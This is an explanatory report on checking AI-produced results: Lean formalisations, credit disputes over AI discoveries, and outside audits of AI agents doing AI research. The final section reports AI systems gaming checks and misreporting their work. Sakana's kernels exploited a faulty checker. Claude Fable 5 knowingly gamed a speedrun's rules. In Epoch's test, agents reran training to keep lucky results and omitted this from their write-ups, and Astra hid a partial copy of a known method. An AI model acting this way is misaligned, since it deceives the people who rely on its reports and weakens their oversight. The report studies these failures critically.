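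OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the Lean proof with the original paper and argued that the Lean proof does not guarantee that the paper's argument is correct.

They introduce the problem with a small example. Let

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that *p*(*x*) is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The claim is true, because *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1) and neither factor can be negative in that range. But the proof factorises *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, where *p*(*x*) is 1. They asked the model to turn this proof into Lean code that compiles, and it found the right factorisation and returned a correct proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might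 conclude that the original proof was correct.

Such repairs are likely because the AI system writes a Lean proof and revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, without access to the written argument. If that argument contains an error, the AI system can succeed only by departing from it.

In OpenAI's case, one difference between the paper and the Lean code involves Lemma 8.6. The lemma starts with a smooth function *F* on a plane where everything repeats in both directions, and gives the function φ whose rate of change in one fixed direction is *F*. The paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of φ using *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, while the closest result in the Lean code uses *m* + 5.

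Both numbers come from treating *F* as a sum of waves. Each wave has a pair of whole numbers **k** that says how rapidly it varies, and |**k**| is the size of that pair. Three factors limit how much each wave contributes to the answer:

- If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of its waves falls at least as fast as (1 + |**k**|)^−(*m*+4).
- Reversing the derivative can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |**k**|.
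- Taking *m* derivatives of the result enlarges it by up to about (1 + |**k**|)^*m*.

With four extra derivatives, the product is (1 + |**k**|)^−3. In two dimensions, the sum of such terms is finite whenever the power is below −2, so four are enough. With five, the power is −4, and the sum is also finite. Lean therefore verified a weaker lemma than the one in the paper. But this routine calculation supports the paper's version too, so the mismatch is no sign of an error.

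Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in a later step. To prove statement C, OpenAI had to rule out a well-behaved flow with the same start and force that never blows up. The paper takes two flows and shows that they must be identical. Along the way, it bounds an effect of pressure by a quantity that measures the velocity difference between the flows. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place, and neither bound follows easily from the other. The paper also cites a published theorem at this point, while the Lean proof uses a more elementary fact.

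Finding these two cases by hand was slow, but when Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the passage, it described each mismatch in just over three minutes. Authors could run such a comparison before publishing a paper with its Lean proof.

### How much the differences matter

They do not affect whether the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct". They explicitly make no claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, but they object that Lean has not verified it. They reasonably want referees to examine the paper as they would any other. If mathematicians accepted a faulty written argument because Lean had confirmed its conclusion, they might reuse the faulty step elsewhere, and later AI models might learn it.

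A Lean proof that departs from the written one can even be useful. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for one of the theorems the classification relies on (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*). They proved that theorem another way, so the classification still holds, and group theorists now know that the published proof has a flaw.

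The differences are much more serious when the aim is to translate a whole text, because the definitions and statements must also match. In spring 2026 Meta announced a library of about 45,000 Lean declarations drawn from 26 mathematics textbooks. Hales lists the project among the milestones of autoformalisation. But Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta had reported formalising 56% of its target statements, and McCarthy could not find a single accurate one. All the code had passed Lean's checks, and other AI systems had reviewed the translations.

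Mistakes of this kind can spread because people build new proofs on old definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that a careless effort would probably "do lasting damage".

### The claim that faithful translation is uncomputable

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can ever translate all mathematics faithfully. Their proof uses definitions that may not define anything.

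Suppose a textbook author takes the equation *x* + *y* − *n* = 0 and defines *N* as the smallest natural number *n* for which it has no solution in natural numbers *x* and *y*. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and writes that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but *r* does not exist. The equation has the solution *x* = *n*, *y* = 0 for every *n*, so there is no such *N*.

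Lean can accept a translation of a meaningless sentence because the translation can give it a meaning. Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The code therefore takes *N* to be 0 and *r* to be 1, and Lean confirms that 4 = 4.

A faithful translator would have to notice that *N* does not exist. That is easy for this equation, but Bastounis and colleagues prove that if the equations may have nine or more unknowns besides *n*, no computer program can decide correctly in every case whether *N* exists. This holds even if the program can use an oracle for the halting problem, the uncomputable problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. The task gets harder without limit as the definitions get more complicated.

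The theorem is sound, but it has little bearing on real translations. It rules out a program that always gives an answer and is never wrong. A practical system could report that it cannot decide, or ask the author to prove that *N* exists, as a good referee would. We have no reason to think human translators could settle every such case either. The theorem also does not show how often mistranslations occur in ordinary mathematics, and neither of the two differences in the Navier–Stokes proof involves an undefined quantity. The examples give better evidence than the theorem does that people should check translations.

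### The checks on the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the Lean code, about 17 million lines. Because there is no paper that the code could differ from, the theorem's statement is the only part that people have to compare with ordinary mathematics.

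The zeta function takes complex numbers as input and encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis says that wherever the function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the input has real part ½. Mathlib already contained a formal version of this statement, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the year before, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit a later proof.

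Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had published detailed results on the day of the release. Between them, the checks covered the main ways in which a Lean proof can mislead:

| Possible problem | Check | Result |
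|---|---|---|
| The code proves a different theorem | Two independent programs compared it with Mathlib's statement | Exact match |
| Someone has altered Mathlib's definitions | Sutherland compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official ones | Identical |
| The proof has a gap or an extra assumption | A command listed the axioms it uses | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The kernel has a bug | Several independently written programs checked the proof | All accepted it |
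| Hidden code interferes with the check | The programs worked on an export that contains no runnable code | No problem found |

Two of the checking programs, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. An undiscovered bug in Lean's kernel is therefore no longer a serious reason for doubt.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks on the university's computers, using the files Alpöge had published. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that Lean's kernel accepted every one. A separately written kernel also checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the main results depend. His checks included the generalised hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a family of related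 functions. Rubinstein explains why the formal statements match the intended mathematical ones, and he published his scripts so that anyone can repeat the work.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, which is made by the same company as the AI that found the proof. This would be a concern if we had only their word for the result, but dozens of other people also compiled the code, and they all obtained the same exported proof.

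Checks that rerun the original code are reproductions. Reproduction cannot reveal a faulty instrument, but it is close to decisive for a Lean proof because all the evidence is in the code.

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, readers using AI models had told Vakil about problems in it.

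### What shorter and simpler proofs add

On 25 November a 76,000-line version of Alpöge's proof appeared, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. This version adds almost no certainty that the theorem is true, but it is less than a two-hundredth of the original length, so a determined group of people could read it.

Explaining the proof is taking longer than checking it. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the case of the zeta function with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November version reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements but proves none of them outright. On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted that the proof still lacked a complete human explanation and the Clay Institute's recognition.

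In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that multiplies two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices in about *n*^2.25 steps, faster than earlier methods. This left open whether a still faster method exists, and many researchers expected the exponent to come down to 2. In November the company added a separate AI-generated proof of a lower bound, which shows that no method can beat 2.25, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean. Outside researchers have since written their own proof that the faster method works. Their proof guards against mistakes in the original, as Lean does, and also shows that someone outside the company understands the method.

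The other result came from an unreleased Anthropic model, which refuted two assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. One, the 3SUM hypothesis, concerns finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that this takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, but the new method takes about *n*^1.9992. The speedup is far too small to be useful, but any fixed reduction in the exponent refutes the hypothesis. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, both specialists in the field, simplified the model's proof and strengthened its result before they published it, which they could hardly have done without understanding the argument.

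## Did the AI system find the result itself?

Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but not whose ideas led to the proof. Three announced results have set off public arguments about whose ideas were behind them: an enzyme system that Anthropic credits to Claude, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and a hypothesis about bacteria that Google's AI co-scientist produced in two days.

In each case the AI system probably took the last step itself, and nobody has shown that it copied an unpublished result. But people contributed more than the announcements suggested. For the enzyme and the proof, only the companies can check whether a model was trained on the private work of the scientists who dispute the credit.

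Human work can enter an AI system's result by four routes:

- Published papers, which the system reads while it works.
- Training data, which may include customers' private chats as well as public text.
- Prompts and hints, including corrections and decisions about which attempts to continue.
- The choice of problem, since someone has to judge what is worth trying and likely to be solvable.

### The repeats beside a known enzyme

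Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system occurs in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

The search began with a single prompt asking for interesting new reverse transcriptases. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and collected some 200,000 of these enzymes. They picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026) traces the result to one agent that noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual phage enzyme. The agent compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and submitted the system for human review.

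Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene of unknown function, and an array of repeats about 200 DNA letters long. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, so the novelty claim covers only the array and the partner gene. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, in which an array stores the sequences that guide an enzyme to the site it cuts.

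Human scientists then did the laboratory work and found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNA molecules when the phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), nobody yet knows what ART does, and no experiment has shown it editing genes.

Many biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes a widely shared post in which one of them argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. The head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post. The history of CRISPR supports the biologist's argument. Researchers first noticed its repeats in 1987, but a gene-editing tool followed only in 2012.

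The objection is partly about wording, since Anthropic had said openly that it did not know ART's function. But the difference between noticing an oddity and explaining it matters to an evaluator. Noticing one among thousands of sequences takes patience and some judgement, but the agents have not yet shown here that they can form the hypotheses, run the experiments and make the many revisions needed to explain it. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT, still called the work "genuinely intriguing".

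Anthropic's biologists also chose a promising family of proteins for the agents to search. In the company's paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that they picked reverse transcriptases as a test case, and that bacterial ones are often encoded in the same stretch of DNA as a partner protein and RNAs that do not code for proteins. ART has much the same make-up, so experts could expect to find such a system in this family, even if nobody told the agents to look for repeats. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

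### Mestre's unpublished work

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team already had the finding. In *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*, Martínez Ron (2026) reports that Rodríguez Mestre dates his description of the system to 2022. The team had not published it. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), which relays a New York Times interview, reports that the team had studied ART and related molecules for four years and had regularly used Claude for the last three.

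Mestre had stored dissertation drafts and other unpublished work on such systems in a private Claude account. He told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding". But he does not claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and he says he cannot show that it did. According to Recul, he finds it more plausible that the search relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. He also raised the possibility that his material had been used to train later versions of Claude, and he has stopped using Claude.

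Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its molecular biologists had no access to records of that input. The statement about training probably refers only to this case, because Anthropic's terms for personal accounts have allowed it since autumn 2025 to train on users' chats with their permission. It would help to know which setting Mestre had chosen.

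Both sides may be telling the truth. They agree that Mestre's team had published no description of the system, and two groups can easily find the same thing independently. Mestre's published papers could also have legitimately helped Claude. Consorcio Madroño, a group of Madrid university libraries, lists a 2022 paper that Mestre wrote with Zhang and others on a diverse family of bacterial reverse transcriptases.

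The overlap is weaker evidence of copying than it first appears. If the agents had picked 20 systems at random from their 3,500 candidates, any particular one would have had only a 1 in 175 chance of being included, but they did not pick at random. A long row of repeats stands out to anyone who looks at the DNA, and a survey of 200,000 reverse transcriptases was likely to include whatever a specialist team had found. Shared arbitrary details would be much stronger evidence of copying, such as the same odd name for the partner gene or the same mistake about where each repeat begins. Nobody outside has been able to compare the two bodies of work.

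In Anthropic's preprint, posted on 11 October, Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the repeats. They trace this to signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the agent saw the pattern in the DNA rather than just reciting it from memory. It is weaker evidence about why the agent looked there, or why it judged this system more interesting than thousands of others. Training on a specialist's notes could have influenced both.

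Anthropic could get stronger evidence by deleting the array from the phage's DNA and running the agents again. An agent that still reported repeats would be relying on memory. If the company moved the array next to an ordinary enzyme and the agents still flagged it, that would suggest they notice such patterns wherever they occur.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working for most of a year on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity and which many mathematicians regard as a step towards Navier–Stokes. Alpöge is an Anthropic employee, but the collaboration was personal. They used both Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The dates below come from the two sides' own accounts and do not conflict.

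| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a blow-up for Euler with a smooth external force | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and sets the model to work on all the open ones | OpenAI |
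| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish their Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |
| 6 September | OpenAI completes the Lean check and talks to Buckmaster | Both |
| 7 September | Buckmaster releases a statement and the Euler result | Buckmaster |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces its proof | OpenAI |

Buckmaster says that on 6 September OpenAI's staff at first told him the model had received only the problem statement, with very little human input. During the call, he says, he learned that a whole team had been involved, that they had tried easier problems first, and that Codex had written the prompt they showed him. He was also struck that OpenAI had proved a blow-up with a smooth external force. He and Alpöge had quietly chosen that version, and he knew of almost nobody else working on it.

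The two mathematicians had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked whether the model had looked at those sessions or been trained on them. Scientific American reports his allegation that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied the model had looked at them but would not say whether it had been trained on them. Buckmaster wrote that he was not accusing anyone and did not know whether OpenAI had used the data.

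OpenAI describes the human input more fully than the account Buckmaster says he was first given. Staff gave the four versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, which could run code and read a cached copy of the internet. A group of nearly 100 agents first solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first launch. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

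By that account, the agents did the mathematics, but people decided where to concentrate a huge amount of computing power and which ideas to spread. The result is strong evidence of what OpenAI's people, agents and computing power can do together, but weaker evidence of what a model can do on its own from a problem statement.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It considers it unlikely, but "cannot rule out", that de-identified data derived from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. This is also possible given the dates, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had their Euler proof almost two weeks before training of the new model began, and OpenAI switched its agents to a further-trained version during the run.

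Even if some of the drafts had reached the model, they could not have supplied the whole answer. Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved the Euler case and believed they had proved a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, but they had not finished checking the second proof in Lean. OpenAI's agents proved the full Navier–Stokes case. Leaked drafts might still have given the agents a valuable start, and an evaluator would then have to credit the model with less than the announcement suggests.

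The similarity of the methods is also disputed. OpenAI says its proofs "differ significantly" from the pair's. Scientific American accepts this for Euler but reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution followed a method similar to the pair's. An innocent explanation is that both teams built on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose papers were public, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea of the programme and thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

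Specialists had also come to expect a different answer. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago "nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes". The magazine traces the change to 2013 work by Thomas Hou and Guo Luo. The recent literature would therefore have given a model trained on it both a reason to look for a blow-up and good guidance on how to build one.

OpenAI's clearest debt to Buckmaster and Alpöge is the rumour, and OpenAI acknowledges it. The rumour wrongly credited the pair with solving two Millennium problems, when they had solved Euler. But it suggested that AI systems could now solve problems of this kind, which is useful to know before spending millions of dollars on one. OpenAI also cites its new model's test results as a reason for the effort, so nobody can say whether it would have tried that week without the rumour.

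### Google's AI co-scientist

In February 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a set of agents built on its Gemini models that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, provided one test. His team studies short stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like particles, and wanted to know how the same stretches get into so many different species.

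The laboratory had worked out the answer over about a decade but had not yet published it. Each particle has a shell and a tail, and the tail determines which bacteria it can enter. The DNA carries instructions for its own shell but takes its tails from phages, including phages that infect other species. When Penadés asked the co-scientist the question, it returned five hypotheses in two days and ranked the laboratory's answer first. According to the BBC, he was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

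Michael Le Page reported in New Scientist in March 2025 that the researchers had given the system a 2023 paper from Penadés's laboratory, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*. The title contains much of the answer. In 2023 the researchers thought that the DNA could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that it can also pick up tails outside the cell, and this was the step the system had to suggest. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces were already in print and that the system had put them together.

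Putting them together was still useful. The laboratory's assumption had held it back, and Penadés said having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years of work. He also found the other four suggestions sensible and began to pursue one his team had never considered. But comparing the co-scientist's two days with the laboratory's decade is misleading, because the co-scientist only proposed the answer, while the laboratory also did the experiments that showed it was right.

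Much less is in dispute here than in the other two cases. Penadés and Google agree on what the system read, and he does not suspect that it saw his unpublished results. No one knows how the system would have done without the 2023 paper.

### Tests for each route

| Route | Record or test | What it cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | A log of every document the system opened, and a rerun with the key papers removed | The model may remember those papers from training |
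| Training data | The training cut-off date, and a search of the data for the disputed work | The data may contain a paraphrase, or material derived from private chats |
| Prompts and hints | A full log of prompts, restarts and selections, and a rerun from the bare question | Staff may have built advice into the surrounding software |
| Choice of problem | A dated list of every problem tried, and a new set that outsiders choose | The outsiders may also favour problems that look solvable |

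Training data is the hardest to check. A cut-off date rules it out as the source only if the human work is more recent than the model's data. Mestre dates his finding to 2022, before Anthropic had released any version of Claude, and a model trained only on data from before then would be far too weak to run the search. An outside auditor could instead search the training data for his text without publishing either side's material, but finding no matching passages would not be conclusive, because companies also train models on summaries, ratings and artificial examples, which can contain an idea without its original wording.

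Researchers can prepare for such a dispute by putting a harmless false detail in their private notes. If a model later repeats the detail, it almost certainly learned from the notes. The detail's absence is only weak evidence that the model didn't, since a model can pick up the main idea and drop the detail.

Reruns give more direct evidence, but they have to use the original model and an old copy of the internet, because ART, the Navier–Stokes proof and the bacterial hypothesis are now public. They also need repeating. If a system finds an answer in eight of ten runs with a certain paper and in none of ten without it, the paper clearly helped, but the system may not have needed it. A system that succeeds one time in five without the paper would still fail all ten runs about 11% of the time. Ten more runs of the co-scientist, which took two days, would be affordable, but each full Navier–Stokes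 run would cost millions of dollars.

Checking logs takes less work, provided that the company kept all of them. OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. An investigator could find the first message that proposes a smooth external force of the right kind, then see what that agent had just read. If it had opened a paper by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, the source would be fairly clear. If the idea appeared with no obvious source, the agent might have invented it or remembered it from training, and the investigator could not tell which from the log.

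Logs of the agents' work would not record why OpenAI's staff chose the problem. To find out, an investigator would need the staff's messages from before the first prompt, including any that show what they had heard about Buckmaster and Alpöge by 1 September.

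## Do AI agents' results in AI research hold up when others check them?

Results in AI research are often easier to check than results about enzymes or crystals, because the product is usually a program that outsiders can run. Checks so far show that AI agents have made real improvements on tasks that a computer can score, but that they also find ways to raise their scores without doing the work, so people have to audit them. On open-ended research questions, the agents that outsiders tested in 2026 did the engineering well but the research badly. Stronger models have come out since, and scores on measurable tasks are rising fast, so these failures may not last.

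### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for speeding up kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic of machine learning on graphics processors. It translated operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning toolkit, into code for Nvidia's processors, then generated many variants and kept the fastest. The company said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

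Faster kernels make AI training cheaper, so this was a claim about AI improving AI. It was surprising because PyTorch already relies on routines that specialists have tuned for years.

Sakana had published its kernels, so outsiders could run them, and within days they found that the speed-ups did not hold up. In an update dated 22 February, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), the company thanked the user main_horse for testing the kernels and admitted that the system had found a way to cheat. The generated code exploited a fault in the checking program, so some kernels scored highly without any test of whether their output was correct.

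This could have happened without anyone at Sakana intending it, because a search that keeps whatever scores best will tend to find any fault that allows a high score.

An agent can game the rules and still make a real improvement. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition model as quickly as possible. Claude Fable 5 cut the best time from 1.98 seconds to 1.828, a gain of 7.6%. Two slightly older models had found no improvement. But the paper also reports that Fable proposed changes that gamed the rules, some of them knowingly, and that people had to go through its solution and remove the false gains. The testers ran the solution 200 times, which was worth doing for a difference of 0.15 seconds because an average of 200 runs varies about 14 times less than a single run.

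### A training method the models had not seen

Making an existing program faster is a narrow task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether an agent could invent a new method. The test used a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. In post-training, developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further for particular tasks.

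GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper. Epoch gave each agent 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, and a strong existing method as the baseline. The agents had no internet access and had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide when to stop.

Epoch scored each agent by the share of SDPO's gain that it achieved:

share = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

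If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a method that scored 51.5 would have a share of 15%.

A generous reading puts Sol's share at 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower. The share fell to 15% when Epoch compared methods after similar running times and excluded gains that broke the terms of the task. Even that 15% may not be original, because Sol seems to have copied earlier methods it already knew. Owen's full report (2026), which has the same title, puts Fable 5's share at 2%.

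The agents' own write-ups gave a much better impression of their results. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest ones. Suppose a method is no better than its baseline, both average 50, and single runs typically vary by 2 points. The best of ten runs will score about 53, so the method will seem to beat the baseline. The transcripts show that both agents recognised this and went ahead. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its reruns at all.

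The write-ups also gave long explanations of new mechanisms that had little effect, and barely credited the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye do not call any of this directly untrue. But people had to check every result, which reduces the benefit of having an agent do the research.

Two newer models came out before Epoch finished its report. The training data for both probably included the SDPO paper, which would be data leakage.

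| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5, separate run | Epoch supplied the paper | Fell short of SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably from training | Tried SDPO, gave up on it, and presented a change that added little |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably from training | The highest score, from a partial copy of SDPO |

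Astra searched the starting code for the term "SDPO" but did not mention the method in its write-up. Its score is therefore little evidence of whether it could have invented SDPO, and this test cannot show whether Astra is a better inventor than Sol. The last three rows are still informative, because if a model knows the method and cannot match the published result, part of its difficulty is in carrying out ideas, not only in having them.

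The test holds the agents to a high standard because Epoch chose a method that was already known to work, and most human ideas for improving training do not. A typical research team with the same budget might also have fallen well short of SDPO. The result comes from a single paper, and it shows only that these agents could not match a successful human project, not that they do worse than an average researcher.

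### Papers that pass peer review

Other developers have submitted papers by their AI systems to conference reviewers. Sakana's AI Scientist generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. In 2025, three papers by its second version went through blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it by prior agreement. Intology reported a more impressive success, a paper by its Zochi system in the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

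One pass in three attempts is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 90%. An acceptance shows only that a few reviewers with limited time found the paper good enough. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain why acceptance is a weak test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* NeurIPS, another leading conference, has twice given the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. NeurIPS also tells its reviewers that they don't have to check every line.

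Such randomness favours anyone who submits a lot of papers, and an AI system can write them cheaply. If each paper has a 10% chance of being accepted, a company that submits three has a 27% chance of at least one acceptance, and a company that submits twenty has an 88% chance. If the company announces only the acceptance, readers can't tell how many papers it submitted.

### Two unpublished research questions

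Kirgis and colleagues devised a stricter check, which they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question from an unpublished paper, then ask that paper's authors to review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. As in First Proof, the agent cannot look up the answer and the reviewers know the question well.

They ran it on two NeurIPS submissions. One was about whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits separately by changing its internal weights. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when a change in the data over time makes TabPFN's predictions worse, but not when the change is harmless.

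For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own computing, additional credit for graphics processors, and access to the open web. It used OpenClaw, software that lets a model operate a computer.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called the experiments "bizarre". In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried a few warning signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no internal signal could work. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent's own alarm beat two published methods on data that the agent had altered artificially, but on real changes in data its score dropped from 0.76 to 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5.

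The logs show how the agents went wrong. Each started with its most ambitious idea, tested it on small or artificial data, and switched to something less interesting after a weak result. The agent on the personality question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents asked an AI reviewer for comments. The reviewer raised many of the faults that human reviewers later found, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats, and neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them.

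If AI models can tell good research from bad, companies could use their verdicts to train better researchers. The AI reviewer's record doesn't show that they can, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed processors and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for things like a software bug, passwords and a deadline extension. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered that part of a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. That would have been a reasonable expectation in 2025, when *EXP-Bench*, a set of 461 tasks from published AI papers, found that leading agents completed only 0.5% of experiments from start to finish. The tasks are different, but that cannot fully explain such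 a large change.

Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant cheating. Their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, whereas Epoch's agents exaggerated their claims, possibly because Epoch's agents had a numerical target to beat and the others had to satisfy a critical reader. The two studies also used different models, which could explain some of the difference.

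There are good reasons to be cautious about the verdicts. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, had their own preferred answers, and were co-authors of the study. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they point out. The sample was also only two questions. But the faults were easy to see, and the agents' own AI reviewer had flagged many of them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days and failed in much the same way.

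They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in Epoch's test, the 2% figure may understate what the underlying model can do.

It is harder to judge how much AI progress depends on research of this kind. Kirgis and colleagues accept that companies may make a lot of progress by improving well-defined scores, which agents already do well. In July 2026 OpenAI said that Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a short and rather vague prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol found the training settings, chose the processors and ran the training script, and an OpenAI employee later qualified the claim. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page document on the model's safety and abilities does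 not mention the episode. As described, Sol's achievement was in engineering, which fits what Kirgis and colleagues' own agents could do, but it would still be useful to a company that trains many models.

### Leaked problems and faulty marking
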